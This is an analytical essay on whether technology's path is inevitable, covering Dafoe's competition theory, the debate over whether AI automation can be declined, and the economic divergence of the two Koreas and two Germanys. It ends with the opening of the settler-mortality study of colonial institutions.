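The discoveries most at risk are those whose importance nobody sees in advance. AI may once have been one of them, but it no longer is. Drago argues that a few voluntary decisions made it arrive decades early. Google published the design behind today's language models, donors funded OpenAI as a nonprofit, and OpenAI released ChatGPT although most of its staff did not expect it to succeed. A speedup of a few years seems more plausible than one of decades. Dafoe points out that the main ideas behind neural networks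 existed long before computing was cheap enough to make them useful, and that once it was, any PhD student could have tried them.

Even if more than one person independently makes every important invention, this is evidence only that inventions come in a fixed order. It is a good argument against a researcher or company that hopes to prevent a technology by declining to work on it, since Americans would still have had telephones if Bell had never worked on them. It is much weaker against a law or treaty that binds everyone, because nobody was trying to stop Hall or Héroult from experimenting.

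Multiple discovery also does not show that a technology's social effects are fixed. The telephone was coming with or without Bell, but who would own the business depended on patent law. Western Union, which owned the rights to Gray's telephone, fought Bell's company in a legal dispute that cost millions of dollars and ended in Bell's favor in 1879.

### Societies that never met

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the peoples of the Americas and Europe had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Yet Barnett and colleagues point out that the Aztecs, like the Spanish, had irrigated fields, street grids around central plazas, dyed cotton, currency, tax officials and a hereditary nobility under a monarch. They infer that problems often have only one efficient solution, and compare this with evolution, which produced very similar eyes in vertebrates and in octopuses and their relatives.

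One of their examples of a widely shared invention is the wheel, which Drago uses against them. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but had no carts or wagons. The Maya built raised, paved roads, one over 60 miles long, but carried everything along them on foot. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull a cart. Drago replies that people could have pushed wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo onto the animals' backs.

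Drago probably puts too much weight on the llamas. A wheelbarrow is not much use on a steep mountain path, and the lack of oxen and horses must have made wheels much less useful. But if the best technology depends on local animals and terrain, societies will converge only as far as their circumstances do. Drago also mentions a geared Greek device for tracking the heavens, built in the second century BC. Nothing as complex appeared again until at least the fourteenth century, so an invention can disappear for well over a thousand years.

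Another weakness of the comparison with Spain is that societies can converge over 10,000 years and still develop the same technologies at very different times. The Aztecs had no iron weapons or ocean-going ships in 1519, though perhaps they would have developed both if they had been left alone for another few thousand years. The two societies may have been on the same path, but the difference in timing helped decide which conquered the other.

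### Selection by competition

The conquest of Mexico suggests a better argument for determinism than the resemblance between Aztec and Spanish cities. A society can go for centuries using a valuable invention only in toys, but only until it meets a society that has put the invention to practical use.

Dafoe set out this argument in 2015, when most historians and sociologists of technology used "technological determinism" as an insult. He separates several ideas that go by that name. Earlier writers such as Jacques Ellul and Langdon Winner described technology as an almost independent force that carried people along. A more modest idea is technological politics, in which people build their aims into objects. The straight boulevards of Paris, for instance, helped cavalry reach rioters. Technological momentum is the inertia of things already built, such as a city so spread out that its residents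 need cars. Unintended consequences are outcomes that nobody chose and no deep pattern required.

Critics known as social constructivists replied that people, not technology, make the decisions. When historians look closely, they find engineers, investors and officials who disagree with each other, and designs that could have turned out differently, such as those of early bicycles. Dafoe accepts much of this, but he told 80,000 Hours that researchers who study single inventions tend to find choice, while those who study centuries tend to find patterns that nobody chose. He said both can be right.

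He compares the dispute to a study of waves. One group of scientists shows that wind makes ripples, and another shows that rocks make splashes. Someone else notices that the water is highest when the moon is overhead. The first two groups would be wrong to laugh at this observation just because nobody has yet explained how the moon could move water.

Dafoe explains the long-run patterns by military and economic competition. Many groups can ignore a new technology at first. But if one group uses it to become richer or stronger, the others must eventually adopt it too or lose resources, and perhaps territory, to that group. This selection by competition can work without many wars, because governments look ahead and copy their rivals before anyone attacks them.

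Competition between societies favors whatever helps them prevail, whether or not it makes anyone happier. Dafoe gives the example of farming, which seems to have left the typical person less healthy for thousands of years. Its spread is easier to explain if farmers outnumbered and displaced their neighbors than if history simply reflected what people wanted.

The theory applies under fairly narrow conditions. A society must have rivals that are able and willing to take its resources, and the technology must help them do it. Competition also needs time to have an effect. The theory covers whole societies and broad kinds of technology, so it predicts that armies will end up with guns but not the guns' shape. People can therefore choose over short periods, in sheltered places and on matters of detail.

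How long a country can go without a technology depends on how large an advantage the technology gives to countries that adopt it. Suppose two countries start out equal, and the one that adopts a technology grows by 3 percent a year while the other grows by 1 percent. After 25 years the adopter's economy is 1.6 times as large, a gap the other country can probably tolerate. After a century it is 7 times as large. If AI instead lets the adopter grow by 20 percent a year while the other grows by 2 percent, the adopter's economy is 7 times as large after only 12 years. Nobody knows whether AI will cause growth like that, but if it does, a country that declines AI will fall that far behind in about a decade instead of a century.

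### Japan and China

Dafoe's main example is Japan. From the early seventeenth century, the Tokugawa shoguns kept most foreigners out and preserved a social order with the samurai at the top. They also brought gunmaking under central control. Japanese gunsmiths went on making matchlocks, but the country gave up two centuries of improvements in firearms. Dafoe goes too far when he says that the Japanese lost the technology altogether.

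In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived in Japan with steamships that could move against the wind and cannon that could bombard the shore. He demanded that Japan open to trade and promised to return with more ships. Fifteen years of upheaval followed, and in 1868 the Meiji Restoration brought in a government determined to modernize. It sent people abroad to learn all they could about Western industry. Japan became a great power within decades.

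The case fits the theory very well. Japan's rulers did make a choice, and it lasted for more than 200 years, until foreigners had both the means and the desire to end it. The sea made invasion difficult, as Rob Wiblin pointed out when he interviewed Dafoe, and a country on the open plains of Asia would have had much less freedom to choose.

But the same foreigners threatened China, which did not modernize in time. Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng (2017) describe Japan as unifying rapidly while China gradually disintegrated, even though China had been centralized for much of its history. They attribute the difference partly to size. In their theory, a foreign threat gives a small state a clear reason to centralize but places conflicting demands on a large one. Haym and Motin (2025), in *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, begin by observing that a threatened state needs an efficient bureaucracy to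 raise the resources for a strong military, and that states differ in how well they can modernize.

So competition may determine what a society has to do to keep its independence, but not whether it will do it. China's rulers had strong reasons to want steamships and modern artillery. A determinist can correctly reply that China suffered heavily for failing to industrialize sooner and did industrialize in the end. But more than a century passed before it did, and a theory that treats Meiji Japan and late imperial China as differing only in their timing leaves out most of what their people would have cared about.

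### North Korea and the problem of falsifiability

North Korea is a much bigger problem for the theory. For decades it has refused or restricted things that make other countries richer, including the internet and private business, and it has fallen much further behind South Korea than the slower country falls behind the faster one in the growth example. Yet the state has survived, even though South Korea is hostile, technologically advanced and claims its territory.

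North Korea's government has survived partly because it has neglected consumer goods but not missiles, hacking or nuclear weapons. It also has a large army within artillery range of Seoul, and China sent troops to save it in 1950. A government with this kind of protection can let its people fall very far behind without losing the country. The case suggests that military competition forces governments to keep up in a few areas, while economic competition alone may not remove those that fall behind. Dafoe himself says that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, although fear of losing to a rival still influences governments.

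This makes it harder to predict what would happen to a country that declined advanced AI. If its nuclear weapons still deterred an invasion, it might survive for a very long time, though poorer than other countries. If AI allowed a rival to disable those weapons, the country would be more like Japan in 1853, which could not fight off the American warships that arrived that year.

Someone who believes in selection by competition could also say that North Korea hasn't had long enough. Drago thinks this kind of answer makes the position of Barnett and colleagues unfalsifiable. They can say that a society that fails to use an invention will use it eventually, and that if people restrain a technology successfully, its advantages must not have been decisive. He also notices that they narrow their claim over the course of the essay. They first say that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies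 whatever it chooses, but later say only that it cannot forgo technologies with quick and overwhelming advantages.

Drago is right that the claim has shrunk, but the smaller claim can be tested if its defenders say beforehand how large an advantage must be and how soon it must appear. Barnett and colleagues partly do this. They treat the worldwide restraint on human cloning as an exception because cloning would take many decades to give a country an edge, and they accept that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal and gas could replace it. These distinctions are reasonable, but the claim can't be tested if its defenders draw them only after the result is known.

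### Whether AI has to replace people

Barnett and colleagues use cleaning rooms to illustrate their argument about AI. A vacuum cleaner needs a person in the room to use it, but a company can build a thousand robots that clean by themselves and clean a thousand rooms at once. Barnett and colleagues think the same reasoning applies to nearly every job, and that any country without AI will quickly fall far behind.

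The claim that no major country can do without AI is different from the claim that no country can avoid replacing nearly all its workers. The first seems likely if AI becomes as useful as its developers expect. The second also requires AI working alone to outperform every combination of people and AI, at almost everything, by enough to matter.

Drago suggests some combinations that might compete. One is narrow systems that do for many other scientific and practical problems what AlphaFold does for predicting the shapes of proteins. Another is a personal model that learns from one person's knowledge and works only for that person. He argues that tools for individuals have more customers than systems that replace whole departments, so their makers would get feedback and improve them faster. Solar power became competitive partly through this sort of learning.

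Drago's argument is weaker now than when he wrote it, because it relied on the poor quality of the agents available in 2025, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had called "slop", and agents have improved greatly since. He also concedes that his alternatives are speculative and that the market for them could collapse if too many customers lose their incomes first. Even if the alternatives are possible, there may not be much time to establish them.

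But complete automation would not settle what happens to everyone who used to work. Barnett has guessed that wages have about a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years. In a passage Drago quotes, Mechanize argues that most people will still live very well, because rich countries already redistribute income on a massive scale and the wealthy have been unable to stop them. That might be right, but the argument relies on taxes, voters and the limits of rich people's political power, so even the company's optimism depends on institutions. Drago answers that Qatar has shared its oil money widely but most states that live off oil have not.

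### Delay and the route taken

In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller accepts a good deal of technological determinism. Societies that farm with plows, for example, place more value on physical strength than those that farm with hoes, and tend to be more patriarchal. But Keller thinks the image of the stream proves less than it is meant to, since a lot of the world's water has not flowed to the lowest point. Some is in mountain lakes, and some has been frozen for over a million years.

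One of Keller's examples of a human glacier is the Amish, who still live without much of modern technology. The example is slightly misleading, because the United States defends their farms from foreign armies and its courts protect their property. But it also shows that a group can escape selection by competition if it lives inside a larger institution that protects it from stronger groups. There is no world government to do the same for a country that turns down AI.

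Keller also argues that how societies reach an outcome matters, even if they all reach the same one. Britain was too small to govern a distant empire forever, so all its colonies would eventually become independent. The Americans fought for independence early and wrote strong protections for free speech into their new system. Canada and Australia separated slowly and peacefully. When India became independent, millions of people were displaced and hundreds of thousands died. Someone who correctly predicted in 1900 that British rule would end would still have known very little about what would happen when it did.

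The example also casts doubt on whether these countries ended up in the same place. India still has border disputes with two nuclear-armed neighbors. "Independence" describes all the outcomes only because it leaves out so much, and "full automation" could likewise describe very different outcomes.

Barnett and colleagues accept that people can affect the timing of full automation. They say the real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to start it. Drago thinks this is inconsistent, since nobody needs to work for something inevitable. That isn't quite fair, because people can sensibly work to make something inevitable happen sooner. But if bringing automation forward by a few years is worth someone's career, delaying it by a few years could be worth just as much to someone who expects it to go badly.

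Keller accepts that delay has drawbacks. Slower progress on self-driving cars means more road deaths, and Keller expects professional groups such as doctors to fight useful AI for selfish reasons. Delay gives people time to adapt and prepare, but it does little good if nobody uses that time. A country that stops alone gives its rivals the advantage that Dafoe describes, and the bigger the advantage, the sooner that country will have to resume development. If all the serious competitors stop together, none falls behind, so the pressure on each comes mainly from the fear that someone will cheat.

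## What divided Korea and divided Germany show

Allied armies occupied Korea and Germany in 1945, and by the end of the decade each country had split into a state with private property and a state with a planned economy. Economists who think institutions decide how rich a country becomes often begin with these two cases. The halves of each country shared a language and most of their history, and their engineers could learn the same physics and chemistry. If little else differed, institutions must explain why one half became so much richer than the other.

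### Korea since 1945

Japan ruled Korea until August 1945. Soviet troops then occupied the North and American troops the South. Two American officers had hurriedly chosen the 38th parallel as the boundary, using a small map. The line cut through existing provinces and was very unlikely to have sorted Koreans by talent or outlook.

*Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2005) makes the best-known case for treating Korea's division as a natural experiment. It describes Korea as unusually uniform in ethnicity, language and culture, with similar terrain and climate on both sides of the line. The North had some advantages, including more coal, iron ore and other minerals, and most of the heavy industry. Noguchi, a conglomerate that accounted for a third of Japanese investment in Korea, was based there and had built the second-largest chemical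 complex in the world and a dam second in size only to the Boulder Dam in the United States. Even so, the economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that the two sides had about the same income per head when they separated.

Kim Il Sung's government in North Korea abolished private ownership of land and capital and took over economic decisions. South Korea kept private property, and after Park Chung Hee came to power in 1961, his government tried to develop the economy through markets and private incentives.

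By 1980, South Korea was about twice as rich as North Korea. *Do Institutions Cause Growth?* (Glaeser, La Porta and colleagues, 2004) puts income per head that year at $1,589 in the South and $768 in the North. For 2000, Acemoglu and colleagues give $16,100 and $1,000, a sixteenfold gap. The two pairs of figures come from different sources, so they aren't suitable for calculating growth rates, but the gap clearly widened a great deal.

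Acemoglu and colleagues reason that geography and culture cannot explain the gap between North and South Korea because both halves shared them. That leaves "only one plausible explanation", which is institutions. Kim Il Sung may have sincerely believed in the 1940s that communism would make the country richer. By the 1980s it plainly hadn't, and Acemoglu and colleagues think the North's leaders kept the system because it protected them.

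### How anyone knows what North Koreans earn

The Bank of Korea, the South's central bank, published an estimate in July 2026 that income per head in the North is about 3.6 percent of the South's, a 28-fold difference, according to The Korea Times.

The North has not published regular national accounts since the 1960s, so the bank has to construct them. Jones explains in *Arms Sales to Russia and Trade With China Drive North Korea's Economic Recovery* that the bank uses South Korean prices and value-added ratios. For example, it takes an estimate of how many tractors the North makes and values them at South Korean prices. It then assumes that the same share of the price as in the South goes on steel, power and parts, and that the rest is income for the people who made the tractors.

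Each step can introduce errors. The count of tractors may be a guess. If a Northern tractor breaks down twice as often as a Southern one, the Southern price is too high, and if the factory wastes steel, less of the price is income. The bank may also miss much of what people grow and sell privately, which would make its estimate too low. Jones adds that prices within the North vary widely by region, and advises taking the estimates "with a grain of salt", though few alternatives exist.

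These problems make the figure of 28 unreliable, but the gap is still enormous. Even if the bank has missed two-thirds of Northern income, the South is more than nine times as rich. Physical measures, which do not depend on prices, also suggest a large gap. Jones puts electricity use per head and fertilizer use per hectare in the North at less than 7 percent of Southern levels, and life expectancy in the South at ten years longer. The North started with the great dam and most of the coal, yet Kim Jong Un named electricity and coal as the economy's main bottlenecks in 2026.

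### War, aid, trade and sanctions

War damage is an obvious confounder, though it explains the gap between North and South poorly. American bombing devastated the North in the early 1950s, and Acemoglu and colleagues concede in a note that it probably wiped out the North's early industrial lead. But the war also wrecked much of the South, and Seoul changed hands four times. If bombing had caused the gap, the gap should have been widest just after the war and narrowed as people rebuilt. Instead, it was about twofold in 1980 and far wider by 2000.

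Foreign aid is harder to dismiss as a cause of the gap, because both sides received so much of it. The United States paid for a large share of the South's imports in the 1950s, while the Soviet Union, China and eastern Europe helped to rebuild the North. Aid alone did not make the South grow quickly, since its fastest growth began in the 1960s as American grants were shrinking. The end of Soviet support probably contributed to the collapse of the North's economy in the 1990s, and so to part of the widening of the gap after 1980. With a different economic system, the North might have coped better with that loss, as several other countries that had depended on the Soviet Union eventually did.

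Unlike the North, the South could also sell to the United States and Japan, then two of the largest markets in the world, and its alliance with the Americans helped it do so. The division gave South Koreans both private property and rich customers, so comparing the South with the North cannot separate the effects of the two.

The North's isolation was partly its own choice, though. China also had a communist government and had fought the United States in Korea, but it began opening to Western trade in the late 1970s. North Korea did not follow, and by Jones's figures, China accounted for 98 percent of its official trade in 2024.

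Sanctions have made this isolation worse, but most of the gap is older than the most severe of them. The United Nations first imposed sanctions over the North's nuclear tests in 2006, when the gap was already very large, and its toughest sanctions date from 2017. An American embargo had been in place since the Korean War, but the North could still trade with the communist countries. The North's output has only just passed its 2017 level. If it had instead grown by 5 percent a year over those eight years, the North would be about 1.5 times as rich as it is, and the gap would be about nineteenfold instead of twenty-eightfold. Even this assumes that sanctions caused all the lost growth, though the North also closed its own border during the COVID-19 pandemic.

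A confounder must be something the institutions did not cause. North Korea's rulers chose to build nuclear weapons, and the sanctions followed from that choice. A researcher who subtracted the cost of the sanctions would remove part of the effect she wanted to measure.

The past few years fit the institutional view less well. According to Jones, Kim used the pandemic to suppress private markets, bring back state price-setting and take autonomy away from enterprises, all of which should have slowed growth. Yet North Korea's economy grew by 3.1 percent in 2023, 3.7 percent in 2024 and 3.5 percent in 2025, mostly because it made weapons for Russia and traded more with China. Over those three years, Russian demand for weapons affected growth more than the rules on domestic markets did. The growth may not have helped ordinary people much, since the currency lost about three-quarters of its value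 against the dollar in two years and rice now costs more than five times as much. It has also barely changed the gap with South Korea, which took decades to open.

### Growth under dictators

Glaeser and colleagues accept that the two Koreas took different paths, but deny that limits on government explain the difference. Both were dictatorships between 1950 and 1980. On a widely used 1-to-7 scale of constraints on the head of government, the North averaged 1.71 over those years and the South 2.16. An investor in Seoul in 1970 could not rely on the constitution, but Park, unlike Kim, happened to want private firms and secure property.

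South Korea became a democracy later, so its average score for political institutions over the half century is much better than the North's. Glaeser and colleagues think this average misleads economists who compare it with growth, because the growth came first. They think poor countries escape poverty through education and good policies, often under dictators, and that political institutions improve once people are richer and better educated.

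Glaeser and colleagues also object to how economists measure institutions. One popular measure, the risk that a government will seize investors' property, ranked the Soviet Union among the ten safest countries in 1984. A dictator who leaves investors alone for the moment gets the same score as a government that the courts would stop from seizing their property. Glaeser and colleagues count only lasting constraints as institutions, and they call an unconstrained ruler's choices policy.

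Acemoglu and colleagues can answer this objection because they separate economic institutions from political ones. Their claim about Korea concerns economic institutions, such as property rights, which differed as much as they could between North and South. Glaeser and colleagues have shown that constitutional limits did not cause the South's early growth, but not that private property was unimportant to it. Secure property is one of the good policies they credit.

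Private property in the South looks like an institution rather than a policy, judged by how hard it is to undo. It lasted through the presidency of Syngman Rhee, the South's first president, then two military coups and the arrival of democracy. State ownership in the North has outlasted two of its three rulers. But the South grew much more slowly under Rhee than under Park, even though it had private property under both, so Park's policies must have made a large difference.

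Political institutions matter when a ruler chooses badly. Almost nothing stopped Park or Kim from adopting the other's policies, so the outcome in each country depended on one man. When the North's plan failed, nobody could vote its leaders out, and they have now followed it for more than seventy years. On this reading, the South was lucky in its dictator's economic ideas, and limits on power would have been most valuable in the North, as protection against a dictator with bad ones. One pair of countries cannot prove this, but it fits both their similar constraint scores and their very different incomes.

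### The poorer half built the bomb

North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, when it was one of the poorest countries in Asia, and it has continued to prioritize weapons since. In September 2025 Kim Jong Un announced a policy of developing nuclear and conventional forces at the same time. Six months later he told parliament that the country had been right to keep "bolstering up our nuclear forces". Jones expects this emphasis on the military to limit the country's growth.

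South Korea could have built a bomb far more easily than the North. Park started a secret weapons program in the 1970s but dropped it under American pressure, and the South now gets about a third of its electricity from nuclear reactors. The North used the same physics to build bombs, and it still doesn't have enough electricity.

The two Koreas' decisions about nuclear weapons are good evidence that governments can choose which technologies to pursue, but both governments were under outside pressure. The South risked losing its American security guarantee if it built them. The North had lost its Soviet patron and faced a much richer enemy, so selection by competition may explain why it wanted a deterrent. Its institutions explain why it could keep spending on one while its people went hungry. The North also shows that a determined government can acquire a dangerous technology despite bad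 economic institutions.

### Germany at reunification and since

Germany provides a second comparison and, unlike Korea, also shows what happens when a divided country reunites under one set of institutions. In 1990 East Germany joined the West and adopted its laws, courts and currency almost at once.

*The Separation and Reunification of Germany* (Becker, Mergele and Woessmann, 2020) reports that income per head had not differed much between the two regions before the Second World War. When East Germany collapsed, its output per head was less than half of the West's. Just after reunification, output per worker in the East was about a third of the Western level, somewhere between Mexico's and Chile's. These figures are rough because a planned economy has no market prices for valuing its output. According to Humanistische Union's *Die ostdeutsche Wirtschaft 35 Jahre nach der Deutschen Einheit*,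 the first official estimate for the second half of 1990 was 29 percent, which statisticians later revised. Part of the drop after reunification may also be due to the currency conversion. The government converted East German marks into West German ones at one to one, so Eastern firms suddenly had to pay their costs in a hard currency.

The East then caught up quickly for a while. Income per head rose from 35 to 65 percent of the Western level within ten years of the fall of the Berlin Wall, according to *The Nasty Gap*, by IWH, an economic research institute in Halle. But the East received a great deal of money along with its new laws. IWH credits both the early privatization of small companies and enormous public investment in infrastructure for the growth. Poland or Hungary, which had to reform without a rich western half, would be a fairer test of what new rules can do alone.

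Progress since then has been much slower, and how large the remaining gap is depends on the measure:

| Measure | East compared with | Level |
|---|---|---|
| GDP per head, without Berlin | West | 72% |
| Index of several economic measures, 2025, without Berlin | West | just under 79% |
| Output per worker | West | 84% |
| Output per worker, with Berlin | all of Germany | nearly 90% |

The figures comparing the East's GDP and output per worker with the West's come from the employer-funded German Economic Institute (IW). *35 Years of Reunification* (Röhl, 2025) gives the productivity gap as 16 percent, and the German edition, *35 Jahre Wiedervereinigung*, gives the GDP figure. The GDP gap is wider partly because a larger share of people in the East are pensioners. The IW's index combines output per head with productivity, capital, research staff and employment. *Ostdeutschland holt wirtschaftlich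 seit fünf Jahren nicht mehr auf* (Tageblatt, 2026) reported in October that the index had stayed at just under 80 percent for five years.

The gap between East and West Germany remains after 36 years under the same rules. If different rules had been its only cause, it should have closed by now. The IW blames weak research, stagnant investment and a shrinking population, according to Nieuws.nl's *Oost-Duitse economie blijft achter, IW-onderzoek toont kloof* (2026). Economists at the ifo Institute in Dresden give similar reasons. They report that incomes in the East are still rising, but that its disadvantage in investment, skilled workers and innovation is partly growing again, according to Pappelbaum's *Ostdeutschland holt wirtschaftlich nicht mehr auf* (2026).

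Gornig (2025), in *Productivity*, notes that firms in densely populated regions tend to be more productive, and that most such regions are in the West. When Gornig compares cities with cities and countryside with countryside, the Eastern regions often do better than the Western ones. The measure in the last row of the table, also from Gornig, counts Berlin as part of the East, which is partly why it looks so much better than the others.

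Some of these weaknesses may be lasting effects of communism. Economists call it persistence when an institution or its effects survive long after the conditions that produced the institution have gone. For example, the East lacks large companies with their own research departments, and understandably few grew up in a planned economy. But some differences between East and West may be older than communism.

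### A border visible in the census of 1925

In September 1944, American, British and Soviet officials meeting in London agreed on the line that would later separate the two Germanys. The armies did not meet along that line, and American and British troops withdrew from a good deal of territory to honor the agreement. The line followed the old borders of German states and Prussian provinces, so it separated regions that already had their own histories.

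Becker and colleagues therefore used data from before the border existed to check whether the two sides already differed. They compared 202 counties in what became East Germany with 652 in what became West Germany, leaving out Berlin. They then repeated the comparison for counties within 100 kilometers of the later border, and again for the 59 counties that touched it. The table gives some of the results. The last two columns show how many percentage points Eastern counties were above or below Western ones.

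| | West | East | Gap within 100 km | Gap in border counties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-collar share of workers, 1925 | 35.6% | 47.4% | +10.8 | +7.3 |
| Self-employed share, 1925 | 27.3% | 18.9% | −6.8 | −3.9 |
| Communist vote, 1924 | 5.0% | 9.9% | +6.8 | +2.1 |
| Protestant share, 1925 | 49.0% | 91.0% | +24.0 | +9.9 |
| Communions per 100 Protestants, 1900–1910 | 55.4 | 39.1 | −22.8 | −18.4 |
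| Women in the labor force, 1925 | 32.5% | 38.5% | +4.9 | +3.7 |

In 1995, eastern Germany had fewer small businesses, emptier churches, more working mothers and a stronger left-wing vote than the West. All of these differences existed in some form by the 1920s, so forty years of communism cannot be their only cause, but it may have enlarged them. In 1937 about 10 percent of births in the East were outside marriage, compared with 7 percent in the West. By 2009 the figures were 58 percent and 27 percent.

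Most of the gaps shrink close to the border. Among the counties that touched it, the difference in religion could be due to chance, and the difference in the Communist vote was barely distinguishable from chance. Comparing neighboring counties is therefore better than comparing all of East and West, but even neighbors differed in church attendance, self-employment and blue-collar work.

These differences are a bigger problem for claims about attitudes than for claims about income. If anything, the East had a head start in 1925, because it had more factories and fewer farms. But its factories were less productive. In 1936 their sales per employee were 84 percent of the Western level, the same percentage as Eastern output per worker today. The match is partly a coincidence, since the two numbers measure different things, but it raises the possibility that the remaining gap is close to what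 Germany would have had without communism.

### Reparations and flight

The two regions diverged further between the war and the founding of the two states. The East had suffered less direct war damage, 686 Reichsmarks per head compared with 839 in the West. But the Soviet Union took far more from its zone than the Western powers took from theirs. Reparations cost 1,065 Reichsmarks per head in the East and 23 in the West, and the removal of factories and equipment cost another 384 in the East and 60 in the West. With occupation costs included, the total was 2,784 in the East and 1,611 in the West. By 1948 the East's industrial capital had fallen to 69 percent of its 1936 level, while the West's was above its 1936 level.

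About 875,000 people had left the Soviet zone for the Western zones by 1949, and another 2.75 million left between 1950 and 1961, when the East German government built the Berlin Wall to stop them. Together, that is about a fifth of the Soviet zone's 1946 population of 18 million.

The fifth of the population who left East Germany differed from those who stayed. Becker and colleagues used a large West German survey from 1971 that asked people what they had been doing in 1939. Among those who had come from the East, 61 percent had more than basic schooling, compared with 39 percent of people who had always lived in the West. They were also more likely to have been white-collar workers (30 percent compared with 20), civil servants (14 compared with 6) or self-employed (10 compared with 7). The survey did not cover people who stayed in the East, so it cannot show directly how the two groups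 differed, but it strongly suggests that the East lost many of its best-educated people. A smaller group of about half a million moved from West to East, at least some of them out of conviction. Of the 19 members of the East German Politburo before the Wall, six had been born in what became West Germany.

In Korea, too, many people moved from North to South before and during the Korean War, and landowners, Christians and businesspeople had particular reasons to go. So even if the 38th parallel divided people almost at random in 1945, the division was less random by 1953.

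### How much the confounders could explain

A rough calculation shows how much of the German income gap these problems could explain. Suppose the whole Eastern economy, not just its factories, had started at 84 percent of Western productivity. Suppose also that the East never replaced the 31 percent of its capital it had lost. If capital earns a third of output, as economists often assume, that loss would reduce output by about 12 percent. Finally, suppose each person who fled would have produced twice as much as each person who stayed. Losing them would reduce output per head by about 17 percent. Together, the three would leave the East at roughly 60 percent of the Western level.

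East Germany's actual level was below half on the eve of its collapse and about a third just afterward. Even these assumptions therefore leave a good part of the gap unexplained, and they greatly overstate the effects of the confounders. Forty years is long enough to replace lost machinery, and many of the refugees left because they disliked the system, so their loss was partly an effect of the institutions. But the calculation is a reason to be less confident about Germany than about Korea, where handicaps of this size could not add up to a twenty-eightfold gap, or even a ninefold one.

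Becker and colleagues say that communism certainly had an effect, but that each claimed effect needs its own examination. The most convincing evidence compares East Germans with each other rather than with West Germans. They cite work by Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln and Paolo Masella on East German children born just before or just after the cutoff date for starting school. These children were nearly the same age, but by reunification some had spent a year longer in socialist schools. The extra year made them less likely to get a college degree and harmed the men's job prospects. The old border, the reparations and the refugees could not have caused this difference, because they affected both groups of children equally.

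### What stolen technology could do

The Western powers also restricted what they sold to the communist countries. From early in the Cold War, a joint committee kept a growing list of banned goods, which came to include advanced civilian products that an army might use. East German factories therefore had trouble getting the best machines, regardless of their own government's faults, and the East responded by spying.

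A database of what East Germany's foreign informants sent home survived the end of the regime. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used it to estimate how much the spying raised total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labor and capital. They estimate that without espionage, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. For example, if the East had been 40 percent as productive as the West, it would have been about 35 percent as productive without its spies.

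In their working paper, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) used a database of 189,725 pieces of information from 1970 to 1989, each with a date, a source and keywords. They matched each piece to an industry by its keywords, then tested whether the industries that received more stolen information later gained ground on their Western counterparts, after allowing for ordinary research spending. The Stasi, the East German security ministry, might have sent its spies to industries that were about to do well anyway, so Glitz and Meyersson repeated the test using only informants who were already in place at the start, and again using cases where an informant suddenly stopped reporting. The estimated effect became somewhat larger. As expected, they also found that East German spying had no effect on the gap between West Germany and other rich countries.

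Most of the benefit came from a few high-quality pieces of information, and they helped most in industries already close to the Western level. Electronics was far behind but also depended heavily on theft. In the working paper, whose estimates differ from the published ones, the West's lead in electronics was 416 percent in 1989 and would have been an estimated 562 percent without the spying.

East Germany had thousands of Western designs and was still far less productive than West Germany, which supports the distinction between knowing a technology and using it well. This doesn't settle how much the export bans hurt the East, because a smuggled blueprint is a poor substitute for a machine that arrives with spare parts and an engineer to install it. The spying also seems to have displaced some of the East's own research. *The benefits of industrial espionage*, a summary from the Barcelona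 School of Economics, adds that a planned economy under a trade embargo may be a poor guide to how much other countries gain from theft, but says the lessons are likely to apply best to centralized states such as China and Russia.

### The same frontier on both sides

The two halves of each country faced the same technological frontier. East and West Germany could both use the transistor, for example, although East Germany had to steal the technology. This makes the comparisons useful for studying institutions, but it also means they cannot show whether institutions matter more than technology.

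Call the income that a country could have if it used the best known methods fully F, and call the share of this that it actually achieves u. Its income is then F × u. If the South achieves 70 percent of what is possible and the North achieves 2.5 percent, the ratio of their incomes is

(F × 0.70) / (F × 0.025) = 28

F cancels out, so the ratio would be 28 whether the frontier had stayed still since 1945 or moved a hundredfold. A comparison at a single date cannot show how much the frontier contributed, so someone who believes that technology accounts for nearly all the improvement in human life since 1800 can accept everything Acemoglu and colleagues say about Korea. Dividing the credit between technology and institutions also requires evidence about changes over time.

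New technology may also depend on at least some countries having institutions that encourage it. North Koreans carry phones that rely on inventions from countries with very different rules, and the Stasi could steal West German designs only because West German firms had produced them. If every country had been run like North Korea, there might have been much less to copy. Comparing two halves of a country misses this effect, because the poorer half relies partly on what the richer half and its allies invent. The comparison could therefore understate how much institutions matter for the world as a whole, even though it clearly shows their effect on one country.

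The institutional differences were also about as large as any in modern history, and far larger than any that an AI law is likely to make. One half of each country kept private property, while the other mostly abolished it with the backing of a foreign army. The division lasted four decades in Germany and has lasted eight in Korea. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, writing that few social scientists would deny the costs of a long period of totalitarian central planning, but that many might doubt whether the differences among capitalist economies or among democracies matter nearly as much. They also accept that Korea is a single case. To find more cases, and less extreme ones, they turned to former European colonies.

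## Colonial origins: the settler mortality study and its critics

European empires governed their colonies in very different ways. Tax rates on Africans in the Belgian Congo approached 60 percent of their income in the 1920s and 1930s. In Australia, where most early settlers were former convicts, they demanded jury trials and elections, and Britain eventually gave way. *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2001) argues that disease explains part of this difference, and that the difference still affects how rich the former colonies are. It is probably the best-known attempt to measure how much institutions affect income, and economists still disagree about whether it worked.

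### From disease to income

The argument has four steps:

1. Europeans seldom settled in large numbers where they were likely to die of disease.
2. Where many of them settled, they obtained secure property and limits on government. Where few did, the colonial power usually set up institutions for extracting wealth.
3. These institutions, or their effects, outlasted colonial rule.
4. Present institutions affect present income.

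Malaria and yellow fever caused about 80 percent of European deaths in the tropics, and the British and French press reported the danger. In the Sierra Leone Company's first year, 72 percent of its European settlers died. When Britain needed a new place to send convicts, a committee rejected an island in the Gambia River as too deadly even for them, and Britain sent them to Australia instead.

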